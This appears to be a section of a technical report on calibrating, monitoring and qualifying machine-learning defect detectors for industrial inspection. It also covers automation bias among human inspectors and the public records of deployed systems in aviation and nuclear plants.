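| 5% | 148th score | 59 |
| 2% | Highest score | 149 |
| 1% | Not possible at 95% confidence | 299 |
| 0.1% | Not possible at 95% confidence | 2,995 |

The study tested the 10 percent setting on *ISP-AD*, a set of images from a screen-printing factory. Across nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the average false-call rate on new images of sound parts was between 4.8 and 6.8 percent. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, one of six runs reached 12.3 percent. The method allows for this, because at 95 percent confidence up to one calibration in twenty may set the threshold too low.

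The guarantee covers false calls but not misses. One detector in the study had a ranking score of 97.4 percent but found only 70.7 percent of the small flaws at its threshold. The share it found ranged from 45.5 to 87.9 percent, depending on which flaw-free images the study used to build and calibrate it. The factory therefore still needs a POD trial at the chosen threshold.

The guarantee also requires the calibration parts and future parts to be exchangeable, meaning that if the two groups were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which group a part came from. The study makes the slightly stronger assumption that all parts are independent draws from one fixed population. A new lamp, alloy or supplier breaks either assumption. A poor choice of calibration parts can too, since 150 castings from one melt give little information about the next melt. When parts within a batch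 resemble each other, the study recommends calibrating on independent batches. It also advises considering whether to recalibrate after changes to the detector, camera, lighting, tooling, material or process.

Sixteen images of sound parts may be enough to update a detector's comparison set after a lamp change, but setting a threshold for a 1 percent false-call rate takes at least 299 sound parts under the new lamp. Until the factory has collected them, the detector has no guaranteed false-call rate, and the factory should rely on its previous inspection method. In a regulated inspection, changing the comparison set or the threshold may require requalification.

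### False calls as an early warning

Once a system is in use, nobody knows which flaws it misses, but people usually check the parts it flags. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore suggests monitoring the false-call rate closely. Sound material is far more common than flaws, so a model has many more chances to make a false call than to miss a flaw. ENIQ expects extra false calls to be the first sign that a model is performing worse on unfamiliar data.

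A factory that inspects 1,000 sound parts a day with a false-call rate of 1 percent should see an average of 10 false calls a day, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Quality engineers commonly investigate when a count is more than three standard deviations from its average, so the upper limit is about 19. If a change doubles the rate to 2 percent, the count will exceed the limit on about half of days, and the factory will probably notice within three days. If the rate triples, it will almost certainly notice on the first day.

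A change that lowers all the scores, such as a fading lamp that makes cracks fainter, has the opposite effect. Assume again that scores follow a bell curve, and that the model finds 90 percent of cracks of a certain size. If every score falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, the false-call rate halves to 0.5 percent, but the model misses about 15 percent of those cracks instead of 10 percent. Inspectors see fewer false calls and may think the system has improved.

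The daily count would rarely reveal that the false-call rate had halved. Its lower limit is about 0.6, so only a day with no false calls would trigger an investigation, and fewer than 1 percent of days would have none at the new rate. Over five days, the factory normally expects 50 false calls, and the lower limit is about 29. At the halved rate it would expect about 25, so it has roughly a three-in-four chance of noticing the change. By then, 5,000 parts have gone through, and the factory has to find and re-inspect those it accepted.

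A repair shop that inspects 20 blades a day needs 250 working days to inspect 5,000 parts, so it cannot rely on counting false calls in either direction.

ENIQ wrote its guidance with supervised models in mind, but test results suggest that its warning sign is more dependable for anomaly detectors. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on videos of blades mounted on a disk, using viewpoints absent from training. PatchCore and reverse distillation, which look for departures from sound parts, produced more false calls, while two detectors trained on artificial flaws missed more real ones. In Wang's example images, new lighting likewise caused a supervised detector to miss flaws.

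The count also depends on people judging flagged parts correctly. In the United 328 case, the inspector dismissed indications close to a real crack, and a monitoring system would have recorded two false calls.

### Other ways to notice a change

Scores contain more information than a count of the parts above the threshold. The August 2026 study recommends recalibrating when the scores of sound parts shift, which implies that someone is monitoring all of those scores. In the fading-lamp example, the average score of 1,000 parts has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations. The drop of 0.25 is eight times as large, so it would be visible in the average on the first day, while it would take a week to show in the false-call count. In a real factory, the average also varies from batch to batch, so engineers should set its limits from several weeks of normal production.

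Input checks examine the image before the model scores it. Software can measure brightness, sharpness, the position of the part and the number of pixels per millimetre, and reject images outside the approved range. It can also compare the image's features with those of the training images. EASA, the European aviation regulator, includes input monitoring among its objectives for learned systems. These checks work from the first image inspected and need no labels, but they do not show whether a change affects detection. A brightness limit may therefore be so tight that it stops production for harmless changes, or so loose that it lets through images in which faint cracks have disappeared.

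Daily reference parts test the camera, lighting and model together. An inspector puts the same cracked parts through the system each morning and compares each crack's score with its past scores. This is much more sensitive than counting how many cracks the system detects. If the detection rate falls from 90 to 78 percent, the average number of misses in a set of ten cracks rises from 1 to 2.2, which nobody would notice in one morning. The cracks should be close to the smallest size that the system reliably finds, because it may keep finding large cracks long after it starts missing small ones. Reference parts do not change when production does, so they cannot reveal a problem with a new alloy or a worn tool.

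Audit re-inspection takes a random sample of accepted parts and examines them with a stronger method, such as CT scanning or cutting them open. It measures misses directly and can find new types of defect. But missed defects are rare, so a change in the miss rate takes a long time to detect. If one part in 1,000 has a defect and the model misses 10 percent of defects, about one accepted part in 10,000 is defective. A factory that re-inspects 50 accepted parts a day will find one missed defect about every 200 days. If the miss rate triples, it will find one about every 67 days, and it will need to find several to be sure that the rate has changed.

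| Monitor | Changes it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False-call count | Those that raise scores | Slow when scores fall, and needs many parts |
| Average score | Those that raise or lower most scores | Does not reveal a rare new flaw type |
| Input checks | Lighting, focus, camera position | Do not measure detection |
| Daily reference parts | Faults in the camera, lamp or software | Do not reflect changes in production parts |
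| Audit re-inspection | Any that lead to missed flaws, including new flaw types | Takes months, and is expensive |

A sensible combination would be input checks on every image, daily checks of average scores and reference parts, and a small continuous audit. The audit can include extra parts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, but some parts must still be chosen at random because a new flaw type may get a very low score.

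### Changes that nobody listed

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), from Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, report that new anomaly detectors often fail in production. In one experiment, they altered each test image with one or two random changes, drawn from blur, noise, lighting and camera position. Such tests are easy to run and can cover thousands of combinations, but according to *Robust AD*, simulated changes often fail to capture the complexity of real ones.

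Changes that have nothing to do with the part can also affect a detector's results. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes replacing the plain backgrounds of a standard benchmark with random textures while keeping the products and flaws the same. Detectors' scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and the ranking of the best methods sometimes changed.

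A method that protects a detector against specified changes in conditions may not protect it against others. Cao and colleagues use altered images of sound parts to estimate how lighting and background affect a detector's features, then limit those effects when the detector is in use. They note that the method does not correct for a change of viewpoint, which they did not simulate. To handle a new viewpoint, it needs images taken from that viewpoint.

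Finding 29 cracks out of 29 supports a statistical claim about all cracks of that size because the 29 represent the wider population. Passing a test under 20 listed conditions supports no such claim about conditions the engineers did not think of, because they chose the 20 themselves. They could instead run a full check of the system on randomly chosen production days. If it passed on 29 days out of 29, they could claim with 95 percent confidence that it would pass on at least 90 percent of days in the period sampled. The claim would not cover parts from a supplier who starts delivering the following year.

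Records of past problems can make the list of changes to test longer and more realistic. An engineer would probably have listed a new camera, but not the afternoon sun that disturbed Pratt & Whitney's thermal images.

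## Experiments on inspectors working with a model

The trials and tests described so far measure what a model finds on its own. Most proposed uses also involve a person, and aviation rules still require a human signature. Whether a cracked blade reaches an engine therefore depends on the inspector and the model together, and the pair can perform better or worse than either one alone.

### Four roles for the model

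ENIQ's 2021 guidance on machine learning describes four ways of dividing the analysis:

| Role of the model | What the inspector examines | Who is responsible for a flaw that the model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | All the data, independently of the model | The inspector |
| Prompting | All the data, with the model's marks | The inspector |
| Selecting | Only the areas that the model marks | The model |
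| Deciding alone | Nothing | The model |

A regulator cannot hold software accountable, so when a model selects or decides alone, the plant operator bears the risk of a missed defect and has only the qualification evidence to rely on.

ENIQ concludes that the model needs qualification in every role, including checking, where the inspector still does a complete analysis. It warns that the model's results could influence the inspector even if the two analyses are meant to be independent. After some months, for example, an inspector knows what the model usually marks and may start to look for the same things. ENIQ also expects the check to expose false calls by the inspector. But if the inspector withdraws an indication because the model did not mark it, a real flaw may pass inspection.

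A prompting model needs qualification because its marks affect where the inspector looks. A selecting model mainly needs evidence on detection and position, and also on type and size if it reports them. A model that decides alone needs evidence on all four.

A model's role in practice can differ from its documented role. If inspectors are supposed to examine the whole image but look only at the model's marks, the model is selecting what they inspect rather than prompting them, and no one has approved that change.

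### How often a flaw gets past both

Three numbers determine the share of flaws that the pair misses:

share missed = m × u + (1 − m) × d

Here m is the share of flaws that the model misses, u is the share of those that the inspector misses too, and d is the share of correctly flagged flaws that the inspector dismisses. Suppose the inspector and the model each miss 10 percent of flaws:

| Arrangement | m | u | d | Share missed |
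|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can reject the part, and their misses are independent | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Either can reject the part, but the inspector misses half of what the model misses | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| The inspector sees only what the model flags | 10% | 100% | 10% | 19% |
| The model decides alone | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

An inspector who reviews only flagged parts cannot find flaws that the model missed but can dismiss flaws that it found, so the review raises the miss rate from 10 to 19 percent. The review is still useful because it stops the factory from scrapping sound parts.

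Lindgren describes an arrangement close to this for composite wing and fuselage skins. A rule-based program, not a learned model, screens ultrasonic scans and highlights features that appear to exceed the limits, such as delaminations (gaps between layers) wider than 6.35 mm. A trained inspector makes the final decision. Lindgren wants people to stay involved partly because statistical methods tend to ignore unusual signals. This is a reason to show inspectors the whole scan, since the software may not mark those signals.

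In the two arrangements where either the inspector or the model can reject the part, d is zero, provided a rule forbids anyone to overrule a flag. If the inspector has the last word and u is 50 percent, the pair does better than the inspector alone only while the inspector dismisses fewer than about 6 percent of correctly flagged flaws.

People also tend to combine their own judgement with a machine's less well than they could. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* starts from earlier findings of this kind. Participants searched X-ray images of bags for knives, with and without a 93-percent-reliable aid, and the researchers compared the results with statistical models of ideal cooperation.

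### One real flaw in a hundred flagged parts

Suppose one part in 10,000 has a flaw, and the model detects 95 percent of flaws and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound parts. Among 10,000 parts, it will flag about 100 sound ones and, on average, 0.95 flawed ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the flagged parts will have a flaw.

A factory that inspects 1,000 parts a day would get ten flags a day and about one real flaw every two working weeks. An inspector who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 99 percent of the time. *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* describes a similar difficulty in ordinary NDT, which is tedious and repetitive because most targets have no flaws, yet demands constant alertness. A model that makes many false calls adds to the problem, because most of the parts it flags also have no flaws.

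CASRA (2021), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, had 122 airport screeners do a simulated X-ray task with an aid that highlights possible explosives. When the aid gave false alarms on 20 percent of harmless bags and only three in ten of its alarms were real, the screeners ignored about half of the real ones. For three in ten flags to be real in the factory example, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 4,500 sound parts.

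If inspectors also ignored half of the correct flags, the pair would miss about 53 percent of flaws, although the model finds 95 percent of them. This figure illustrates a risk and is not a forecast, because a screener has a few seconds and a queue of passengers, while an inspector can put a flagged blade under a microscope. Sending every flagged part to a different test is safer than letting someone clear it by looking at the same image again. In the example, this would add about 101 tests per 10,000 parts.

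Lowering the decision threshold can increase the number of missed flaws for the same reason. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection from 95 to 98 percent and false calls from 1 to 5 percent. The inspector then has about 500 flags to review instead of 101. If the extra work raises the share of flagged flaws that the inspector dismisses from 10 to 20 percent, the inspector and model together miss 21.6 percent of flaws instead of 14.5 percent. These dismissal rates are invented, and a factory can learn its own only by testing inspectors and model together at the threshold it intends to use.

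### Trainees checking a faulty aid

The most direct evidence on automation bias in NDT comes from Bertović's 2016 dissertation from Germany's federal materials-testing institute, *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*. Bertović gave 70 NDT trainees seven eddy-current images of a weld with 36 real indications and asked them to check a report supposedly produced by evaluation software. Bertović had planted seven errors in the report: three missed indications, two wrong sizes and two false calls. Half of the trainees read that the software was almost always correct, and the other half read that it was not always correct.

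The 68 trainees in the final analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, and each accepted at least one. What they had read about the software's reliability did not measurably change how they rated it afterwards. In screen recordings of 44 trainees, those who overlooked two or three of the indications the software had missed zoomed in on fewer places.

These results fit the formula above. The software missed 8.3 percent of the indications, and the trainees overlooked 58 percent of those. They also removed about 1 percent of the indications that the software reported correctly. The formula gives a combined miss rate of 5.8 percent, and the actual rate was 5.7 percent. The assumption that an inspector misses half of what the model misses is therefore realistic, at least for trainees.

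Checking raised the detection rate from 91 to 94 percent but lowered the share of correctly sized indications from 94 to 86 percent. About 71 percent of the trainees changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that some misunderstood the sizing rule or made mistakes in the spreadsheet. A size that is too small can let a defect pass.

The experiment had no group working without the software, so it cannot show whether the trainees would have done better alone. A separate experiment with ultrasonic images raises that possibility, though the images were different. Its participants, who had no aid, missed an average of one indication in 37, about 3 percent. The planted errors affected about 18 percent of the task, far more than anyone would tolerate in a real system, and they appeared early. Trainees who noticed an error among the first seven indications went on to accept 2.9 errors on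 average, compared with 4.1 for those who noticed one later. People who work for months with a model that is nearly always right may check it less than these trainees did.

Researchers disagree on whether experience protects against automation bias. Bertović cites research on professional pilots in which those with more experience relied more on automated cues. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, and the survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check the advice. Inspectors do have a reason to check, but their motivation gradually declines when real flaws are rare, and this decline is hard to reproduce in an experiment lasting an hour or two.

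### Factory workers and heat maps

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested whether workers make better use of a model when it shows them where a defect may be. In 2021, 48 employees of a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards in at most 35 minutes. Twenty-eight of the boards had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Every worker saw a photograph of a good board and the model's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, which highlights the suspicious areas in colour.

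| | Defective boards found | Sound boards rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Workers with the score and heat map | 93.0% | 0.4% |

The right-hand column follows from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of defective and sound boards judged correctly.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone. The model flagged 26 of the 28 defective boards, and these workers must have approved at least three of the 26 on average. Workers with heat maps found about as many defects as the model and rejected fewer sound boards. They took no longer than the workers who saw only the score, at about five seconds per board.

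It is less clear whether heat maps help people catch a model's misses. Workers who saw them overruled 96.9 percent of the model's errors, against 86.4 percent for the others. But according to the published rates, the model made only five errors, two of which were missed defects. One board in seven was defective, so the experiment did not test attention to rare defects. It also had no group working without the model, so it does not show what the score and heat map added to the workers' own skill.

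Senoner and colleagues also excluded two workers from the main analysis because they had approved every board, although the conclusions held when the team added excluded workers back. A safety trial should include such workers in its main analysis, because an inspector who approves everything misses every defect.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* reports more mixed results. In two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, highlights sped up the work, but their effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the model and the highlights were. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that use software-checking tools, also reviews research on people and offers a likely explanation. Explanations can make people rely too much on a machine, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is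 easy compared with doing the task unaided.

Checking is easy when a component is missing and a photograph of a good board is on the screen, but hard when a weak warm spot could be either a crack or grit. In the United 328 case, the software had already marked the right place and the inspector still dismissed the indications, so a heat map would have added little.

A model can also flag a defective part but mark the wrong place on it. If a blade has a crack at the root and the model marks a harmless scratch near the tip, an inspector who checks only the scratch may pass the blade. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues studied such miscues with airport screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, and CASRA (2025) reports that miscues can reduce detection. A trial should therefore count a flaw as found only if the model marks it in the right place.

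### Engine-shop staff and a new factory installation

In *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection*, Aust and Pons (2022) compared 50 staff of an engine maintenance company (18 inspectors, 16 engineers and 16 assembly workers) with a commercial deep-learning prototype on the same parts. The staff were 63.8 percent accurate on 20 borescope images of compressor blades, and the prototype was 47.4 percent accurate. The prototype found no bent blades and far fewer nicks and dents than the staff did, but it made half as many false calls.

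Current detectors would probably do better than the 2022 prototype, which was given still images instead of its usual video. The pattern of misses is more useful than the scores. Both people and software had trouble with nicks and dents. If this holds for newer models, the misses of an inspector and a model are not independent, and the 1 percent in the table above is too optimistic.

On photographs of separate blades, the staff and a second program, which compared each blade's outline with that of an undamaged one, had different strengths. The program found every curled tip, while the staff missed 11 percent. But it often missed dents on the flat of the blade because its developers had built it to look for edge damage. Nobody in the experiment worked with the software, so the results cannot show how much better an inspector and the program would do together.

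In the most recent industrial trial, *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) installed a robot arm with a camera on a working production line at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A detector marks suspected flaws on cooker hoods, and an operator decides whether to accept each hood. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the factory cut the station's operators from three to one. Operators reported significantly lower mental demand and looked at the hood 82 percent fewer times.

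The team considered the detector's accuracy of about 85 percent acceptable because an operator checks every region it flags. These checks catch false calls but not misses, and the published results do not include the share of flaws that operators missed before and after the change. The operator can still reject a hood, but looks at the product so few times that the detector largely determines what the operator sees. The worst outcome of a missed flaw on a cooker hood is probably a scratch that the customer finds. For a turbine blade, the miss rate would have to be measured before any time savings could be considered.

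### Evidence from radiology

Three questions that matter for inspection have so far been tested better in hospitals than in factories. One is whether an aid makes people miss flaws they would have found without it, which Bertović's experiment could not settle. Bertović describes a trial by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) in which film readers looked for breast cancer in 60 mammograms. Readers with computer marks found fewer of the cancers the computer had not marked than readers without them, apparently because unmarked areas looked safer to them than they were.

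Inspectors' reliance on a model may change over the years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists reading more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned to use the software well or stopped checking it, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none, so a trial with one or two inspectors could give a misleading result for a whole workshop.

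Heat maps may not always improve the response to a model's errors. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 American radiologists and 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps made the radiologists more accurate overall, but those who saw the maps overruled 50.8 percent of the model's errors, compared with 57.7 percent for those who saw only a score. The maps seem to have made the radiologists follow the model more, including when it was wrong.

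None of these figures carries over directly to parts inspection. Half of the mammograms in the 2004 trial showed cancer, and doctors order a scan for lung clots because they already suspect one. When nearly all flags are false, as in the factory example, inspectors may come to dismiss more of them over time. Radiologists also have medical histories and later scans to compare with, while an inspector may know only a blade's part number.

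### Ways of dividing the work

A factory can have the inspector record a verdict before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered first and then saw advice from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time. None had been more accurate than the AI on their own, and all improved after seeing its advice. But when others could see how much they relied on it, about a quarter fewer ended up more accurate than the AI. An inspection company should therefore use records of changed verdicts for safety analysis and keep them out of staff appraisals.

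An inspector who knows that a check will follow might also become careless. In Bertović's test with human partners, participants found as many indications when they believed a colleague would repeat their work as when they believed they were working alone. The test was a single session, and relying on a model every day may have a different effect. Having the inspector read first also saves no time, because the inspector still examines everything. To get the full benefit, the procedure should allow the model to add indications but not remove any, and a different test should settle disagreements.

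Hiding the model's numerical score is a smaller change, and there is little evidence for it. In a simulated subway checkpoint, operators worked with either a plain alarm or one that also showed how likely a threat was. With the plain alarm, they got better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones as the aid became more reliable. With the likelihood display, they did best when the aid was 80 percent reliable, and at 90 percent their performance fell below that of the aid alone. This suggests showing inspectors a plain mark when the model is very reliable, and storing the score for monitoring. The workers at Siemens also made poor use of a bare score, although that experiment did not compare it with a plain mark.

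The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. If an inspector has to fill in a long form to add a crack that the model missed, but can accept a clean result with one click, some cracks will go unreported. Accepting and rejecting a result should take about the same effort.

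A model can also refer images it cannot judge to a person. Suppose a selecting model misses 5 percent of flaws and the inspector dismisses 10 percent of the flaws it flags. Together they miss 14.5 percent. If the model also sends the inspector the 5 percent of images on which it is least confident, and these contain half of the flaws it would have missed, the combined miss rate falls to about 12.3 percent, but the inspector's workload rises from about 100 images per 10,000 to about 600. The benefit depends on the model having low confidence on the flaws it misses, and it may confidently classify a new kind of flaw as sound. The appliance factory flags low-confidence results before the robot acts on them, but Ünal and colleagues do not report the effect.

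Limits on shift length rest mostly on older research. Norman Mackworth's experiments on radar watchkeeping in the 1940s showed that people detect fewer rare signals after about half an hour. The Siemens sessions lasted at most 35 minutes and Bertović's ultrasonic sessions up to two hours, so neither shows how well inspectors review flags in the seventh hour of a shift. Rotating inspectors between tasks every half hour or so is a reasonable precaution, but a factory needs its own measurements to justify a longer period.

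Planted flaws can provide those measurements. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the crack-copying software that Virkkunen and colleagues used for training could do the same for welds. The system tells the inspector immediately afterwards whether the flaw was a test, so no sound part is scrapped. This also gives inspectors feedback, which the inspectors in the United 1175 case never had. Bertović cites research showing that warning people that an aid can fail does little to reduce automation bias, but that people who have experienced its failures in training check it more.

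Some planted flaws should carry the model's mark, to measure how often inspectors dismiss a correct flag (d in the formula). Others should be unmarked, to measure how often inspectors miss what the model misses (u). By the 29-of-29 rule, if inspectors accept all of 29 marked flaws, that would show that they dismiss fewer than 10 percent of correct flags. If they miss 15 of 30 unmarked flaws, the true miss rate is probably between 31 and 69 percent. Collecting those 30 results at one unmarked flaw a day would take six working weeks.

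## Records from systems in use

Records from inspection systems in repair shops and power plants could show how often the systems miss flaws in ordinary work. These systems may run for years on parts that nobody prepared for a test, while experiments on inspectors last hours or days. Few of these records are public, and most come from the organisations that built or bought the system. In every case below, a person still makes the final decision on an indication.

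### Three Air Force tools

The US Air Force Research Laboratory combines rules that copy an inspector's reasoning, simulations of the signal, and statistical or machine-learning methods. Lindgren describes three examples, which differ widely in how much they learn from data and how far the Air Force has tested them.

The oldest system looks for fatigue cracks in a wing beam of the C-130 transport aircraft. Ultrasound reaches the cracks by creeping along curved surfaces inside the structure, but other features, present only in some parts of the beam, return similar echoes. The developers simulated the sound's paths and wrote algorithms that separate crack echoes from the others, partly by how an echo changes as the probe moves. They refined the decision rules on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities, using mock-ups and parts cut from real aircraft.

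The Air Force put the tool into service in 2004, after a full POD study. Contractor teams collected the data and checked its quality, the software marked suspected cracks, and an NDT engineer decided which to pass on to the structural engineers. Lindgren does not give the POD figures or the number of cracks found since. This is the only one of the three tools that draws on a large data set, but the methods he names are closer to signal processing than to a modern neural network.

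The second tool is the rule-based program for composite wing and fuselage skins. It looks for gaps between layers and for porosity above 2 percent. It compares the echoes from the front and back of the panel, because a harmless feature and a rejectable gap can look alike in the overview image. Lindgren writes that the program greatly speeds up inspection but that exact figures are not available for publication. He does not say what evidence the Air Force required before using it.

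The third tool helps inspectors read eddy-current scans of rotating engine parts. It estimates the size and depth of a buried inclusion by adjusting a simulated signal until it matches the measured one, and it alerts the inspector if a fatigue crack seems to be growing from the inclusion. In 2023 the developers were still refining it ahead of formal validation, so it had no service record.

### Turbine blades in repair shops

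In February 2025, GE Aerospace (2025) announced that it was sending its Blade Inspection Tool to more than a dozen shops, its own and its customers', that service the LEAP engine for narrowbody airliners. Technicians had already used the tool for about three years on the larger GEnx engine. They fix a camera in place, and the tool counts and numbers each blade as it rotates into view. Software uses "machine vision-based defect recognition" to choose the images that the technician reviews. On the first two stages of GEnx high-pressure turbine blades, the tool cut processing time from 3 hours to 1.5.

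GE Aerospace also claims better accuracy than a standard borescope inspection, but the announcement gives no detection rate, false-call rate or list of flaw types, and it names no authority that accepted the tool. Part of the time saved may come from the fixed camera and the automatic numbering. The announcement also does not specify whether technicians look at the images the software does not select. If they don't, the software has the selecting role in ENIQ's scheme.

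*Developing and Qualifying an ML Application for MRO Assistance* (Ebel, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper from the Technical University of Berlin and Siemens Energy, reports weaker results for a network that inspects blades from power-station gas turbines. After a shop has stripped and cleaned a blade, cameras photograph it, and the network marks damage on a 3D model. Its accuracy was 80.5 percent for flaking, 74.1 percent for lost material and 54.2 percent for surface cracks.

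The company accepted the system through its own internal qualification, which checked the data and model, the IT system, the user interface and the working process in turn. Inspectors could label production images only after passing a test against a reference set that experienced engineers had labelled. The team set a first threshold of 80 percent for the performance scores and had experts label more images whenever the model fell below it. The paper does not report that the crack score later met the threshold.

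Even a model that met the target could miss one crack in five. The scores don't measure the size of the missed cracks and could not justify an inspection interval. The paper presents the network only as an assistant to the inspector, who makes the decision.

### Reactor heads in the United States and Sweden

The fullest public record comes from nuclear power. In a pressurised-water reactor, 60 to 80 tubes pass through the thick steel lid of the vessel, and cracks can form in the tubes and near the welds that hold them. During a shutdown, a probe scans each penetration with ultrasound, and analysts look through several kilometres' worth of data, nearly all of which shows nothing harmful.

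The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body that works with power companies, and an outside contractor developed a model that picks out the parts of the data an analyst should examine. The training data came from retired vessels, new vessels and practice pieces. All the real flaws in this data ran along the tube, so the developers copied and altered signals to add flaws running around it.

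EPRI first ran the model on old data from a US plant where inspectors had missed or misjudged flaws in several successive inspections. The model flagged 13 percent of the data, including every flawed region in each inspection. None of the accident investigations included such a test. EPRI's test is valuable because it includes flaws that people missed, although EPRI does not say how many.

In early 2022 a US power company let EPRI try the model during a regular shutdown. EPRI's team analysed the same data as the company's qualified inspectors, without communicating with them. The team began with data from the previous shutdown, and the model flagged about 5 percent of it. Many of the flags came from a harmless condition at the end of the tubes, so the developers retrained the model on site with three files from that earlier data. They then tested it on benchmark data to make sure detection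 had not got worse.

The retrained model flagged about 2 percent of the new data from 78 penetrations, or 141 metres out of 7 kilometres. The flagged parts included every relevant location that the qualified inspectors had reported, and review took an average of about four minutes per penetration. Most flags came from the weld boundary or from mechanical marks, which an analyst has to look at anyway. About 13 percent had no identifiable cause in the tube.

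The 5 percent figure is the better guide for a plant that has never used the model, because the retrained version had already learned from this reactor head. The model also could not be retrained on site in a qualified inspection, since any change to the frozen model invalidates the qualification. EPRI does not give the number of relevant locations, so the agreement with the inspectors could be based on very few flaws.

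The first qualified use followed in 2025, at two units of the Ringhals plant in Sweden. Swedish rules require inspection systems for reactor vessels to be qualified. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), the Swedish qualification body assessed the method in open tests, on pieces that the inspectors could study beforehand, and in blind tests. The model had to flag every known flaw in the blind pieces before any analyst could begin. The analysts then reviewed the flagged areas, with access to the rest of the data, and all of them passed.

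Vattenfall, which owns the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden, used the model to screen all the ultrasonic inspection data before analysts saw it. At first the analysts did not trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was not missing anything, and Vattenfall relied on it from the start of the second shutdown. Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), a press release from the company that developed the system with EPRI, confirms that people made the final decisions.

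The strength of the evidence from those days of double-checking depends on how many real flaws the data contained, and neither account gives the number. If there were ten and the model flagged all ten, the analysts could be 95 percent confident that its detection rate was above about 74 percent. If there were none, they learned only that the model had not missed anything they could see. Their growing trust may have been justified, but it would probably have grown just as fast whether or not the data contained flaws.

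In laboratory tests of commercially available systems, researchers working for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that one reactor-head model did not reach 100 percent detection. Another did, but with more false calls.

### Drones that photograph aircraft

Aviation authorities have accepted drones that photograph an aircraft's outer skin, mainly to look for lightning damage. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* explains that an operator or an aircraft manufacturer can obtain this acceptance. An airline can change its own maintenance manual and show its national authority that the drone is equivalent to the usual inspection. This acceptance may cover the airline's whole fleet, but other airlines cannot rely on it. A manufacturer can add the drone to the manual for one aircraft type and one task, and every operator of that type can then use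 it.

Delta Air Lines took the first route. Its engineers compared drone and conventional inspections across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, invited the FAA to observe, and submitted the data in autumn 2023. The FAA accepted the plan early in 2024. Delta's *Industry first* reports that trained staff evaluate the photographs and decide whether the aircraft can fly, and that the drones help them decide up to 82 percent faster.

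Airbus took the second route for its A320 family in 2021, with drones from the French company Donecle. According to AviTrader's *Donecle announces new AMM task for A320 aircraft* (2021), the three years of supporting work included theoretical analysis, laboratory tests on panels with several paint schemes, and a comparison of manual and drone inspections at five airlines on three continents. Airbus reviewed the data, which also went to the FAA and EASA.

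Neither acceptance covers using a model to read the photographs. Delta's staff review every one, and the head of the drone maker Mainblades told Aviation Week that current approvals still require this. A reviewer takes 20 to 30 seconds per photograph, so 1,000 photographs of a large aircraft take one person between 5.6 and 8.3 hours. Some users already have software mark possible damage to shorten this time. Donecle's chief executive wants software to remove about half of the images from the review, so that it would select which ones people see. The chief executive did not expect fully qualified AI to complete such inspections until around 2028.

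The airlines' comparisons therefore support using the camera and flight path, because people reading drone photographs report about the same damage as people on a platform. The comparisons do not establish how much damage both groups miss, and neither Delta nor Donecle gives those rates in the accounts above.

### Why misses stay out of the record

| System | Who accepted it, and on what evidence | What the accounts leave out |
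|---|---|---|
| C-130 wing beam | US Air Force, after a POD study | POD figures, and cracks found or missed since 2004 |
| Composite skins | US Air Force, evidence not stated | Detection rate and time saved |
| GE Aerospace blade tool | Not stated | Detection and false-call rates, flaw types |
| Siemens Energy blades | The company, after its own four checks | Crack detection by size |
| Ringhals reactor heads | Swedish qualification body, after open and blind tests | Number of flaws in the tests and in the plant |
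| Drone photographs | FAA for Delta, Airbus for the A320 | Damage missed by drone and by hand |

Most of the results that companies publish are about inspection time, which they can measure on every inspection. Missed flaws go unrecorded, because an accepted blade goes back into an engine and may not be inspected again for years. A system that misses 20 percent of cracks produces nearly the same daily records as one that misses 2 percent, with only a small difference in the number of rejected parts.

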